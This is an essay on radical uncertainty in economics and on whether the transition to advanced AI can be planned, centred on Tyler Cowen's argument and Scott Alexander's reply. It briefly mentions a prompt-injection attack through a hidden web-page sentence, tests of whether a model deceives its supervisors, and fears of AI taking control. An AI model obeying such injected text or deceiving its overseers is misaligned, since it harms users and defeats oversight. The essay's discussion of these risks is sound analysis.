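# Radical uncertainty and whether the transition to advanced AI can be planned

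## What radical uncertainty means, and what counts as a plan

Radical uncertainty means having to make a decision when nobody can put well-founded probabilities on the possible outcomes, or even list them all. The idea comes from economics, where scholars have argued over it for a century, and it now plays a large part in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are improving fast, and well-informed people disagree about how they will affect jobs, economic growth, public safety and the distribution of power. Some want governments to plan the whole transition. Others reply that a plan needs a forecast, that nobody has one worth trusting, and that societies will have to adjust as they go.

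Clive Crook, a columnist on economic policy, stated the premise of that reply in *After every economic norm is blithely tossed aside, what's the future?* (2025). He suggested that AI might matter as much as the move from farming to manufacturing and might arrive much faster. He wrote that everybody who claims to know where the current upheaval leads "is either lying or deluded". He reasoned that the models behind expert predictions rest on data from times without such shifts. Crook was writing about forecasters and investors and did not take the argument further. The economist Tyler Cowen had already argued in a 2023 essay that because the future is unpredictable, we should press ahead and adapt. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the kind of uncertainty and on what counts as a plan.

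### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why firms earn profits when competition should push prices down to costs. He traced the answer to an ambiguity in the word "risk", which people use for both measurable and unmeasurable chances. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind, where someone knows from calculation or statistics how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and called the rest "uncertainty". Under uncertainty there is usually no such group, because the situation is almost unique.

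Knight gives the example of a perfect die, whose odds anyone can calculate without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds that a house will burn down, but can estimate them by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count, and has to rely on judgment. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* also describes a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting. The maker can't predict which bottles will burst, but can treat the loss as a regular cost, like wages or corks. This is why Knight wrote that risk "does not preclude perfect planning". He was thinking of firms in a competitive market, not government programs, but government planners can also allow for chance when they know the odds.

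Some questions about AI are of this kind. Suppose a hospital has run a scan-reading system on thousands of past scans and compared the results with confirmed diagnoses. If new patients resemble the old ones, the hospital can estimate how many errors to expect in the next thousand scans and staff the department accordingly.

Knightian uncertainty, as the term is now usually used, means that people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known description in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), where he graded examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly so, and the weather moderately. He then listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, "the obsolescence of a new invention", and the place of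 private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Two of them are very close to current worries about how soon AI will make older technologies worthless and who will own the gains. The number of office jobs in twenty years is a fair modern counterpart. It may rise, fall or stay about the same, and there are no earlier AI transitions from which to work out the odds.

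Ignorance is worse, because the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. Knight mentioned it in only half a sentence, on occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, discussed it at much greater length in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), writing that "we often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." They dropped Knight's pair of terms and divided uncertainty into resolvable and radical. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution, and radical if they can do neither.

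Examples of ignorance have to come from the past, because naming a possibility now adds it to the list of known ones. Someone listing software security problems in 2015 would hardly have thought that an attacker could hide a sentence of plain English in a web page and make an AI assistant reading the page obey the attacker instead of its user. This form of attack is now familiar. Such possibilities are even harder to foresee with a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. If AI is one, many of its effects will come through inventions that nobody has made yet.

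Kay and King's category of radical uncertainty is very wide. Kay's short 2020 article, also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, uses the coronavirus pandemic as its illustration. The book had told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. He may be right, but a health ministry could have stocked masks without that number. A danger can be radically uncertain in its timing and details and still be familiar enough in kind to prepare for, whereas nobody can stockpile against a danger that no one has thought of. "Nobody knows what AI will do" can refer to either situation, and the case against planning is much stronger in the second.

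### Is uncertainty only risk with weaker evidence?

Many economists and statisticians have denied that Knight's distinction has any use. Their case starts with *Truth and Probability*, an essay the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 (Ramsey 1931). Ramsey treated a probability as a degree of belief. He argued that a person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, or somebody can make a "book" against them, which is a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

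Such a book needs only two tickets, one that pays $1 if AI has raised unemployment by 2035 and one that pays $1 if it has not. A person who knows nothing about the matter but will pay 60 cents for either ticket will buy both for $1.20 and is certain to lose 20 cents, because only one ticket pays. If the same person values each ticket at 40 cents and will sell at that price, a buyer can take both for 80 cents and collect $1. Only prices that add up to exactly $1 prevent a certain loss, and such prices behave like probabilities. The argument does not require people to have numbers in their heads. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript of 1929, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading and presented probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility, that is, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability.

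The American statistician Leonard Savage turned this into a full theory in 1954. One of his postulates for rational choice, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions would have the same result when some event occurs, that result should not affect the choice between them. If a person's choices satisfy the postulates, an observer can infer from those choices alone which probabilities the person is acting on. Knight's unmeasurable uncertainties then become measurable, and the distinction is reduced to a difference in how much evidence supports each probability. Kay recounts that Milton Friedman therefore declared the distinction invalid.

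If Savage was right, "nobody knows" is not a neutral starting point in the AI debate. Someone who claims complete ignorance of the consequences and then recommends rapid deployment is acting as if disaster were unlikely enough, or the benefits large enough, to justify the risk. Someone who recommends a ban is acting on different estimates, and it would be fair to ask both people to state theirs.

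Knight himself conceded much of this. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, he accepted that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, and that there are "all gradations" between a homogeneous class of insured lives and a one-off judgment. He also held that when only a single case is at issue, there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty, because the person deciding turns the opinion into a rough fraction and acts on it as on any other probability. He had reservations about this claim, but a society goes through the arrival of advanced AI only once, so his text is weak support for anyone who wants to derive a policy from the mere fact of uncertainty.

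Kay's answer to Ramsey is that sensible people mostly refuse to bet. They say "I don't know", partly because whoever offers the bet probably knows more than they do, and no one can draw them into a set of bets that guarantees a loss if they don't bet at all. This defense works well for private citizens but less well for governments, because a government that declines to act on AI has still made a choice with consequences. Keynes saw this difficulty and wrote that the need for action compels people to behave as if they had done the calculation they know they cannot do.

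Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave a better answer in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
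|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Each choice looks reasonable, because the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 in bet I but anything from 0 to 2/3 in bet II, and exactly 2/3 in bet IV but anything from 1/3 to 1 in bet III. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring IV to III implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which reduces to P(black) > P(red). The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, under which the yellow column should make no difference, since bets I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV. Formal rules for choosing without probabilities, such as going by the worst outcome, don't account for the pattern either, because every bet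 has the same best and worst payoff.

Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than running a controlled experiment, and the answers varied. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. A minority did the reverse and preferred the unknown odds. The result is compelling because many people, including Savage, stood by their choices after Ellsberg had shown them that those choices conflicted with the axioms. Ellsberg called such behavior deliberate and orderly. He also found that Knight had imagined a similar comparison and wrongly supposed that a man who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were even.

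Ellsberg argued that people consider the quality of their information as well as the odds it suggests. He used "ambiguity" for situations where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and where people's expectations differ widely. His examples included the results of research and development, and forecasts of AI's social effects fit the description at least as well.

So the claim that a reasonable person must act on a single set of probabilities is at best contested. The urn example shows little more than that. All the possible colors are known in advance, so it models Knightian uncertainty and has no bearing on ignorance of what the possible outcomes are. It also does not settle AI policy. A preference for known odds would favor caution only if the consequences of holding AI back were better known than those of going ahead, and the future of a world that forgoes a major technology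 for decades is uncertain too.

### Comprehensive plans, adaptation and precaution

"Plan" is also ambiguous. A comprehensive plan is a program fixed in advance that sets goals, steps and responsibilities for a whole transition. Adaptation means letting the technology spread and correcting harms as they appear. Precaution means restricting or delaying the technology before anyone has established the harms. People in this debate often confuse planning with precaution, so an argument against central foresight seems to count against any restriction. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of treating the lack of a plan as proof of recklessness.

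Comprehensive planning, adaptation and precaution each require different knowledge. A comprehensive plan requires the most, because its later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. Adaptation doesn't require a forecast, but it relies on harms appearing early enough, and staying small enough, for people to correct them. Precaution doesn't require probabilities, but it does require some idea of what to hold back and what people lose in the meantime. Ignorance is therefore a problem for all three. It may hide the harms people must notice in order to adapt, or the benefits they give up through precaution, as easily as it disrupts a plan's schedule.

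These approaches can also be combined. A legislature that forbade the training of AI systems above a certain size for six months, with no program for what came next, would be taking a precaution without a plan. A health ministry could instead write a five-year program under which ten hospitals adopt a diagnostic system in the first year, an outside body compares their results with those of other hospitals in the second, and a named official may then extend the system or withdraw it. This program sets goals, steps and responsibilities in advance, but the decision to keep the system depends on the results. Knight's own mixed list of ways to meet uncertainty included better prediction, control of the future, and steering industry away from its most uncertain lines, which is a form of precaution.

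Kay and King, who did most to revive the idea of radical uncertainty, still see a point in planning, but they give up the search for the best plan. For Kay, a sound strategy or plan is "robust and resilient" to events its makers did not predict. He names two engineering properties that help, modularity, which lets one part fail without bringing down the whole, and redundancy, which is spare capacity beyond the apparent minimum. King, in a summary of *Radical Uncertainty*, points to the larger safety margins that banks have had to build up since the financial crisis. A bank's extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so the regulator who requires it doesn't have to guess where the next crisis will start. Robustness partly solves the problem of ignorance, but only for shocks that hit something the planner thought to protect.

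In Project Syndicate's *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty* (2023), William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, describes rescuing a life-sciences company in which his firm had, as he puts it, "invested in ignorance". He learned to secure in advance enough cash to buy time when something unforeseen goes wrong, and enough control to change course. Neither requires predicting what will go wrong, but both cost something, since idle reserves lower returns in ordinary years. To discover new possibilities, he recommends experiments, most of which fail, and he notes that governments as well as investors can pay for them. His example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American military's research funder, whose program managers serve fixed terms, pay for work on specific needs of the armed forces, and have a mandate to accept failure.

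## Tyler Cowen's argument from unpredictability, and the charge of fallacy

Janeway responded to uncertainty with cash reserves and the power to change course. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, drew a bolder conclusion from it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He was answering people who feared an existential risk, meaning a danger of human extinction or some equally final loss, from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

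The essay starts from the sheltered lives of its readers. Nearly all living Americans, Cowen wrote, have known only a period in which their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. He expected AI to end the technological calm, and thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end the dominance as well. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody who was alive when printing or fossil fuels arrived foresaw what they would bring, and nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term results of radical new technologies.
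2. AI is a change of that order.
3. So every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, human extinction included.
4. The old stability is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
5. AI will bring immense benefits, can help with other existential risks, and may prolong American leadership.
6. Therefore "we should take the plunge."

Cowen also explained why he thinks intelligent people talk themselves into alarm. Destroying is easier than creating, so anyone who imagines the future from scratch can describe disaster more easily than success, which requires many things to fit together in ways nobody can yet see. People become more pessimistic the longer they argue about it. He nevertheless supports research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

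### From unforeseen effects to unlikely scenarios

Gutenberg's contemporaries may have foreseen more than Cowen allows, but even if they foresaw very little, people can be right about the direction of a change while missing every detail. Nobody watching early humans master fire could have predicted steel, but they could easily have guessed that the large animals nearby were in danger. The central worry about AI is about as general. If people build machines that are much better than they are at reaching goals, and the machines' goals differ from theirs, people will probably lose control of their future. That may be mistaken, but a bad record at forecasting details is weak evidence against it.

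Cowen makes an exception for the short term, which he thinks people can predict imperfectly. The faster AI develops, the more events this exception includes. A developer that tests whether its next model will deceive its supervisors is forecasting how that model will behave in the coming months. If the decisive events follow soon after such tests, as many people worried about AI expect, they fall within Cowen's exception.

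Cowen also draws reassurance from printing and fire. The press helped to bring about the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen says that anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat." But AI could be as unpredictable as printing and still turn out badly. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gives a reason for doubt in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones, who has since taken leave to work for the AI company Anthropic, points out that earlier technologies made human intelligence more valuable because they took over only physical tasks and a few narrow mental ones. A technology that did every task at no more than the human cost might make human intelligence less valuable. Jones agrees with Cowen that nobody knows where the automation of intelligence will finally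 lead, but his argument weakens the comparison with earlier technologies that Cowen finds reassuring.

Cowen expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad." That is a prediction about the long-term results of a radical technology, and by his account nobody is good at predicting those results. He could defend it as a bet based on the record of past inventions, and the bet may be sensible, but he would then no longer be agnostic about how AI will turn out.

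Cowen's explanation for pessimism, that destruction is easier to describe than a good outcome, is better than his critics usually admit. An American in 1900 could not have named most of the jobs that farm workers' grandchildren would hold once machines did the farming, but that was weak evidence that no good outcome would come. Cowen trusts that people will find solutions nobody can list in advance, which is what he means by his "inner Hayekian," after the economist Friedrich Hayek. But destruction is also easier to bring about. If a complicated arrangement has many ways to fail and few ways to work, someone with no further information should expect it to fail. Societies usually avoid failure because people notice problems and fix them. Those who worry about AI doubt that people will still be able to do so when the problem is a machine more capable than they are.

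Cowen also complains about arguments with nine parts built on eight new concepts. Long arguments deserve suspicion. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all nine are right is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. But a 13% chance of extinction would be terrible. And if a step is wrong, only this particular argument fails. The same disaster may still happen in another way, and the argument that everything will go well also has steps that could be wrong.

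### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, "it'll be fine." Alexander says that people reasoned this way for years about AGI, assuming it was far off because they had no idea when it would arrive. He writes that sometimes things happen soon even when nobody knows when to expect them.

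Alexander couldn't decide what the strongest form of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three. One is that things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so the base rate (how often an event has happened in similar past cases) is very low. Departing from that rate would take a strong argument, and nobody has one under such uncertainty. Alexander replies by asking readers to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation could hardly be more uncertain, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the ship is harmless. No alien starship has ever come, so there is no base rate for them, and the same goes for AI that surpasses humans.

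Alexander shows how easily anyone can find a base rate. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a species in the human line has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and by his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. People on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk took shape, call trading base rates like this "reference class tennis."

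A small correction makes both figures less extreme but leaves them far apart. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has occurred s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), so a short record never produces certainty. The estimate becomes 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successor species. Even the optimist's figure is uncomfortable, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of 80 million.

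Both records are also poor evidence. Any civilization able to list its past inventions will find that none of them ended it, however dangerous inventions are. The species record overstates the danger, because it includes gradual descent, in which the older population turns into the newer one rather than being killed by it. Nor did any of these species design its successor or test it before release. AI is like other inventions in that people build it, sell it and can change it, but it is like a new species in that it may act on its own and compete for resources. Deciding which resemblance matters more requires an argument about AI, which Alexander rightly says Cowen did not give.

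Another reading is that there are so many possible futures, say 100, that extinction has only a 1% chance. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be peaceful traders, scientists, missionaries, long dead, or on their way to colonize Venus, and killing everyone is only one more possibility. Someone who thought of more scenarios could push the estimate below half a percent. This reasoning works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific. One of Alexander's aliens has a religion that obliges it to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and that scenario shouldn't get the same weight as one in which the aliens want to study humans.

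The last reading is that a claim nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the early days of the coronavirus. As he tells it, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. This reading fits Cowen least well, since he calls extinction a distant possibility.

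Alexander objects that "distant possibility" is too vague. It might mean 33%, which was his own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or the 5 to 10% that he took from a survey as the typical AI researcher's view, or 1%. These call for very different policies, and the phrase lets a reader dismiss the danger without choosing among them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a later survey, from 2024, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A survey of opinion can't settle how dangerous AI is, and Cowen would say that these researchers can't predict the future any better than he can. But calling the possibility "distant" is also an estimate, and he has to defend it too.

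### How the list of outcomes sets the odds

Counting scenarios raises an old problem in probability theory. Under the principle of indifference, people assign the same probability to each outcome when they have no reason to favor one over another. Those probabilities then depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

| How someone lists the outcomes | Items that are extinction | Probability of extinction with equal weights |
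|---|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Extinction; 99 kinds of survival | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 20 kinds of extinction; 80 kinds of survival | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 99 kinds of extinction; survival | 99 of 100 | 99% |

Every row assumes the same knowledge about AI. Philosophers call this the partition problem, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are partitioned, and someone who is ignorant has no reason to prefer one partition to another.

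The row with 20 kinds of extinction is the most awkward for Cowen. Each of its 100 scenarios has a probability of 1%, so he would be right that every specific scenario is unlikely. But extinction has a probability of 20%, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios add up. Many different scenarios might end in extinction, such as an engineered disease, a war fought by machines, or a slow takeover of land and energy. Cowen puts extinction "on a par" with single scenarios, which treats a large group of scenarios as if it were one.

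Cowen could answer that the bundle of outcomes that end in extinction is small, because people are numerous and live all over the planet. A disaster that killed nearly all of them would still not be extinction. That is a serious reason for a low estimate, but it is also an argument about how people might die and what would prevent it, and he says nobody should bother with arguments of that kind.

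The partition problem also applies to Alexander's argument. He holds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific case behind it. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" But the 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into "true" and "false" and weighting them equally, as in the table's first row. Alexander therefore treats these two possibilities as comparable, the same assumption he criticized Cowen for making about a list of scenarios.

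The rule breaks down once the statements are related. Take the claim that AI will cause human extinction this century, and the narrower claim that it will do so by means of an engineered disease. Someone who knows nothing about either would, by the rule, give 50% to both. Extinction by disease is one way of going extinct, so

P(extinction) = P(extinction by disease) + P(extinction by other means).

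If someone assigns a 50% chance to humanity surviving and a 50% chance to AI killing everyone with a disease, they must assign zero chance to extinction by any other means. They would then be certain that if AI kills everyone, it will use a disease, even though they started out knowing nothing about the question.

Or take three futures, exactly one of which will happen: humanity dies out, survives in charge of its affairs, or survives without being in charge. If this person gives each a 50% chance, the probabilities add up to 150%. Ramsey's bookmaker could sell them a $1 ticket on each future for 50 cents, collect $1.50, and pay out $1 whatever happened.

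Alexander has a partial defense. With real nonsense words, nobody knows how the statements are related, and a person who knows that three futures exclude one another is no longer totally ignorant. He also meant the rule mainly as a challenge to people who claim pure uncertainty and then name a comfortable number. He doesn't use 50% for AI himself, and says he reached 33% only after a good deal of thought. The challenge still works against Cowen, because uncertainty alone doesn't justify calling the risk "distant". But it doesn't justify 50% either, so optimists don't have to treat 50% as a neutral starting point and argue for a lower number.

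Anyone who wants to put a probability on extinction therefore has to base it on evidence about AI. The alternative is to decline to name a single probability, much as most of the people Ellsberg questioned declined to act on one for his urn. "Radical agnosticism" is a good name for this alternative, but someone who adopts it cannot consistently call extinction a distant possibility.

### If stability is ending anyway

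In attacking Cowen's Marginal Revolution essay, Alexander skips the best part. He quotes Cowen's statement that all the possibilities are distant and then goes straight to the line about taking the plunge. Between those passages, Cowen raises an objection to his own argument by asking whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground, because the calm of the past few decades is over whatever people decide about AI. He says the useful question is whether they get something in return for the upheaval.

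On this reading, Cowen avoids the charge of fallacy because he is comparing two uncertain futures, not inferring safety from ignorance. Let V stand for the unknown value of a world that has lost its old stability, and B for the benefits of AI. If going ahead gives V + B and holding back gives V, the unknown V cancels, and we can prefer going ahead without forecasting it.

The argument works only if AI adds no large unknown of its own. If AI does add one, going ahead gives V + B + A, where A stands for everything AI might do to the world apart from the expected benefits, including extinction. Holding back still gives V, so A does not cancel. The two changes that Cowen says are ending the calm also differ in whether they depend on AI. American dominance may fade whatever anyone does about AI. The absence of radical technological change is ending largely because companies are building AI, so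 Cowen can treat this change as something that will happen anyway only if nobody can hold AI back. In that case, A appears on both sides and cancels.

The defense therefore depends on whether AI can be held back, which the essay discusses only briefly. Cowen wrote that international cooperation was not an option, since countries could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. He argued that waiting would mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. When The Free Press republished the essay in May 2023, the editor's introduction summed it up as saying that AI "cannot and will not be stopped." In an August 2026 column for the same outlet, Cowen answered "Not much" when asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly. He thought a financial bust would make little difference, because Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing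 after the dot-com crash.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement, which supports Cowen. Alexander, however, reports that AI companies have themselves begun to suggest coordinating to slow progress. Such suggestions are easy to make and don't prove that a slowdown would hold, but they make it harder to treat "no option on the table" as a fixed fact, particularly since the option depends partly on whether influential people keep declaring it hopeless.

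Even if Cowen is right that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, how fast to build it remains an open question. Suppose, for illustration, that building it within five years carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, that five more years of safety research would cut this to 6%, and that other dangers, which AI could help to prevent, carry a risk of 0.2 percentage points a year in the meantime. Waiting five years then adds 1 point of risk and removes 4. If the other dangers came to 1 point a year, waiting would add 5 points and remove 4, so building sooner would be safer. Stability is ending in both cases, but the safer choice depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk and how bad the other dangers are, and the no-stasis premise establishes neither.

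Cowen's support for alignment research fits awkwardly with his argument from unpredictability. He compares the research to the work people do to improve every other technology, which rarely needs a forecast for the next century. But someone who funds it presumably thinks that researchers can identify some of what might go wrong, and that an AI built after the research succeeds will be better than one built before. That is a reason to care which comes first. Cowen doesn't say in the essay whether builders should wait for any of the results.

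The premise does rule out complacency, both about refusing AI and about AI itself. Refusing AI would not preserve the world of 2022, and people who favor precaution have to explain how a country that holds back would cope with everything else that is changing. But Alexander's starship is also coming whether or not anyone wants it, and nobody would take that as a reason to stop preparing. Cowen adds that a civilization that turned away from more intelligence would lack self-confidence and might perish as a result. That is a point about character, and a confident society could just as easily show its confidence by insisting that the machines be reliable first.

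### The arms race and its winner

In 2023 Cowen called the prospect of extending American dominance "a factor of critical importance." He still holds that view, and by 2026 he thought much of that extension had been achieved. In *AI With a Western Soul*, a February 2026 podcast interview with The Long Game, he said that the smartest AI systems are Western in outlook and that this is arguably the biggest win for soft power in history. In March, The Free Press ran his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" under a line saying that government brakes on AI are tempting but America's enemies won't apply any.

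In the column's closing passage, which he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argues that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which may become "the bad guy itself." He has the United States in mind and cites the Vietnam War. He recommends faster technology, capitalism and careful military procurement, along with what he calls a precautionary element, some of the anti-war suspicion of government that the New Left and libertarians shared in the 1960s and 1970s.

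Cowen thus went from treating American leadership as a clear benefit of pressing ahead with AI to treating it as a possible source of the worst result. He deserves credit for saying so. But he can't rank one danger above all the others without some idea of how likely and how bad each is, and in 2023 he had told people who made such estimates about extinction that they were under an illusion of predictability.

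Others reject the premise that countries are in a race. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, objects that the metaphor turns a technology with broad economic benefits into a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss. It advises countries to secure their place in global production networks instead. That might persuade the government of a mid-sized economy, but it doesn't address the fear that a rival army will get advanced AI first, and that fear is enough to support Cowen's argument for speed.

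### The demand for a bet

Cowen also argues that people who worry about AI should bet money on their predictions if they believe them. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he told them to buy puts that are far out of the money. A put is a contract that gains value when the price of a share or an index falls. One that is far out of the money pays only if the price falls a long way, so it costs little and usually expires worthless. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these puts and, if nothing happens, treating the money as a mistaken insurance policy. Hardly any of the people who worry about AI do this, and he suspects that deep down they think things "really won't be that bad after all."

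The post opens with an objection from the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will greatly boost the economy, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI will kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a visible catastrophe during which the puts would pay off, well before humanity went extinct.

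The political columnist Matthew Yglesias answered the challenge in September. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. He followed their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but not their advice to take a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommend bets that the whole market will rise steeply. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction. Although the danger motivates their policy advice, share prices depend on the transformation. Yglesias argues that, in market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is "a little embarrassing" that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

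Yglesias is right about what follows from the beliefs, and a decision not to buy put options reveals little about whether someone sincerely fears extinction. Suppose a worried investor sees a 10% chance of extinction over twenty years, mostly by sudden routes, and a 1% chance each year of an AI crisis that crashes the market but leaves time to spend the winnings. Suppose too that $10,000 of one-year puts would pay $500,000 in such a crash and nothing otherwise. The expected payout is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000, so this investor can sincerely fear extinction and sensibly keep the money. If the annual chance of such a crisis were 4%, the expected payout would be $20,000 and the investor ought to buy. Cowen's challenge therefore works against people who predict a slow and public breakdown. As he says, insurance can be worth having at poor odds, but only for people who expect to be alive and able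 to collect.

The puts would also pay out for reasons unrelated to any danger from AI. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the economics writer Duncan Weldon describes how investors' fears about AI changed over about two years. They first feared that AI would not work well enough to repay the money spent on it, then that it worked so well it would destroy software companies, and most recently that shares were too expensive. If an overpriced market crashed because AI had disappointed, someone who had bought puts out of fear of AI would make a lot of money despite having been wrong. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has at least as good a reason to hold puts as someone who fears it.

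Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* records another common answer to Cowen, which is that extinction by AI is an unknown unknown that markets can't price. Cowen's reply to a similar claim is that if markets misprice such risks, put options are a bargain. That follows only for someone who thinks the options are underpriced, and an agnostic has no view on that. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, traders can't either, so their calm is not evidence of safety. Cowen was more reserved about his own forecasts. In his column that August saying that not much could stop AI, he allowed that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but declined to say how likely this was because he was not giving investment advice.

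### Half a point of growth

Cowen has been far more definite about the economy as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a talk in New York in which Cowen forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2% a year to 2.5%. He expects less than the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley talk of, because government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up 40 to 50% of the economy and will be very slow to adjust. He also predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. After twenty years, an extra half point of annual growth would leave the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, and Cowen thinks it would be enough to keep the national debt manageable.

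Slow sectors alone don't account for that figure. If half of the economy stays at 2% growth and the total reaches 2.5%, the other half grows at only 3% on a simple average. If the responsive half grew at 10%, the total would be 6%, at least until the slow half made up a larger share of spending. So the forecast also depends on AI having a modest effect in sectors where nothing impedes it, and the size of that effect depends on how far the technology improves. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he did not feel qualified to judge whether AI progress would keep accelerating or level off.

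Other economists who study the matter are far from agreeing with him. Jones also expects slow tasks to act as weak links that hold back the rest, and notes that American income per person has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years, through several technological revolutions. That favors a low estimate for some time. But he thinks growth might eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automated nearly all of those links. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who also leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion of growth within three years. Forecasts that range from half a point to an explosion are better evidence for Cowen's premise that nobody can predict such things than for his own prediction.

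Cowen's agnosticism and his growth forecast may be compatible. A forecast can be the middle of a very wide range, and an agnostic who has to name a figure may not trust it much, although Cowen gave his 2.5% without a range and alongside a conclusion about the national debt. He may also think that growth is easier to predict than survival, because economists can measure how slowly hospitals and universities adopted earlier inventions, while extinction has no track record. This position is reasonable but narrower than radical agnosticism. It treats growth as close to risk and extinction as a case of Knightian uncertainty, and it gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

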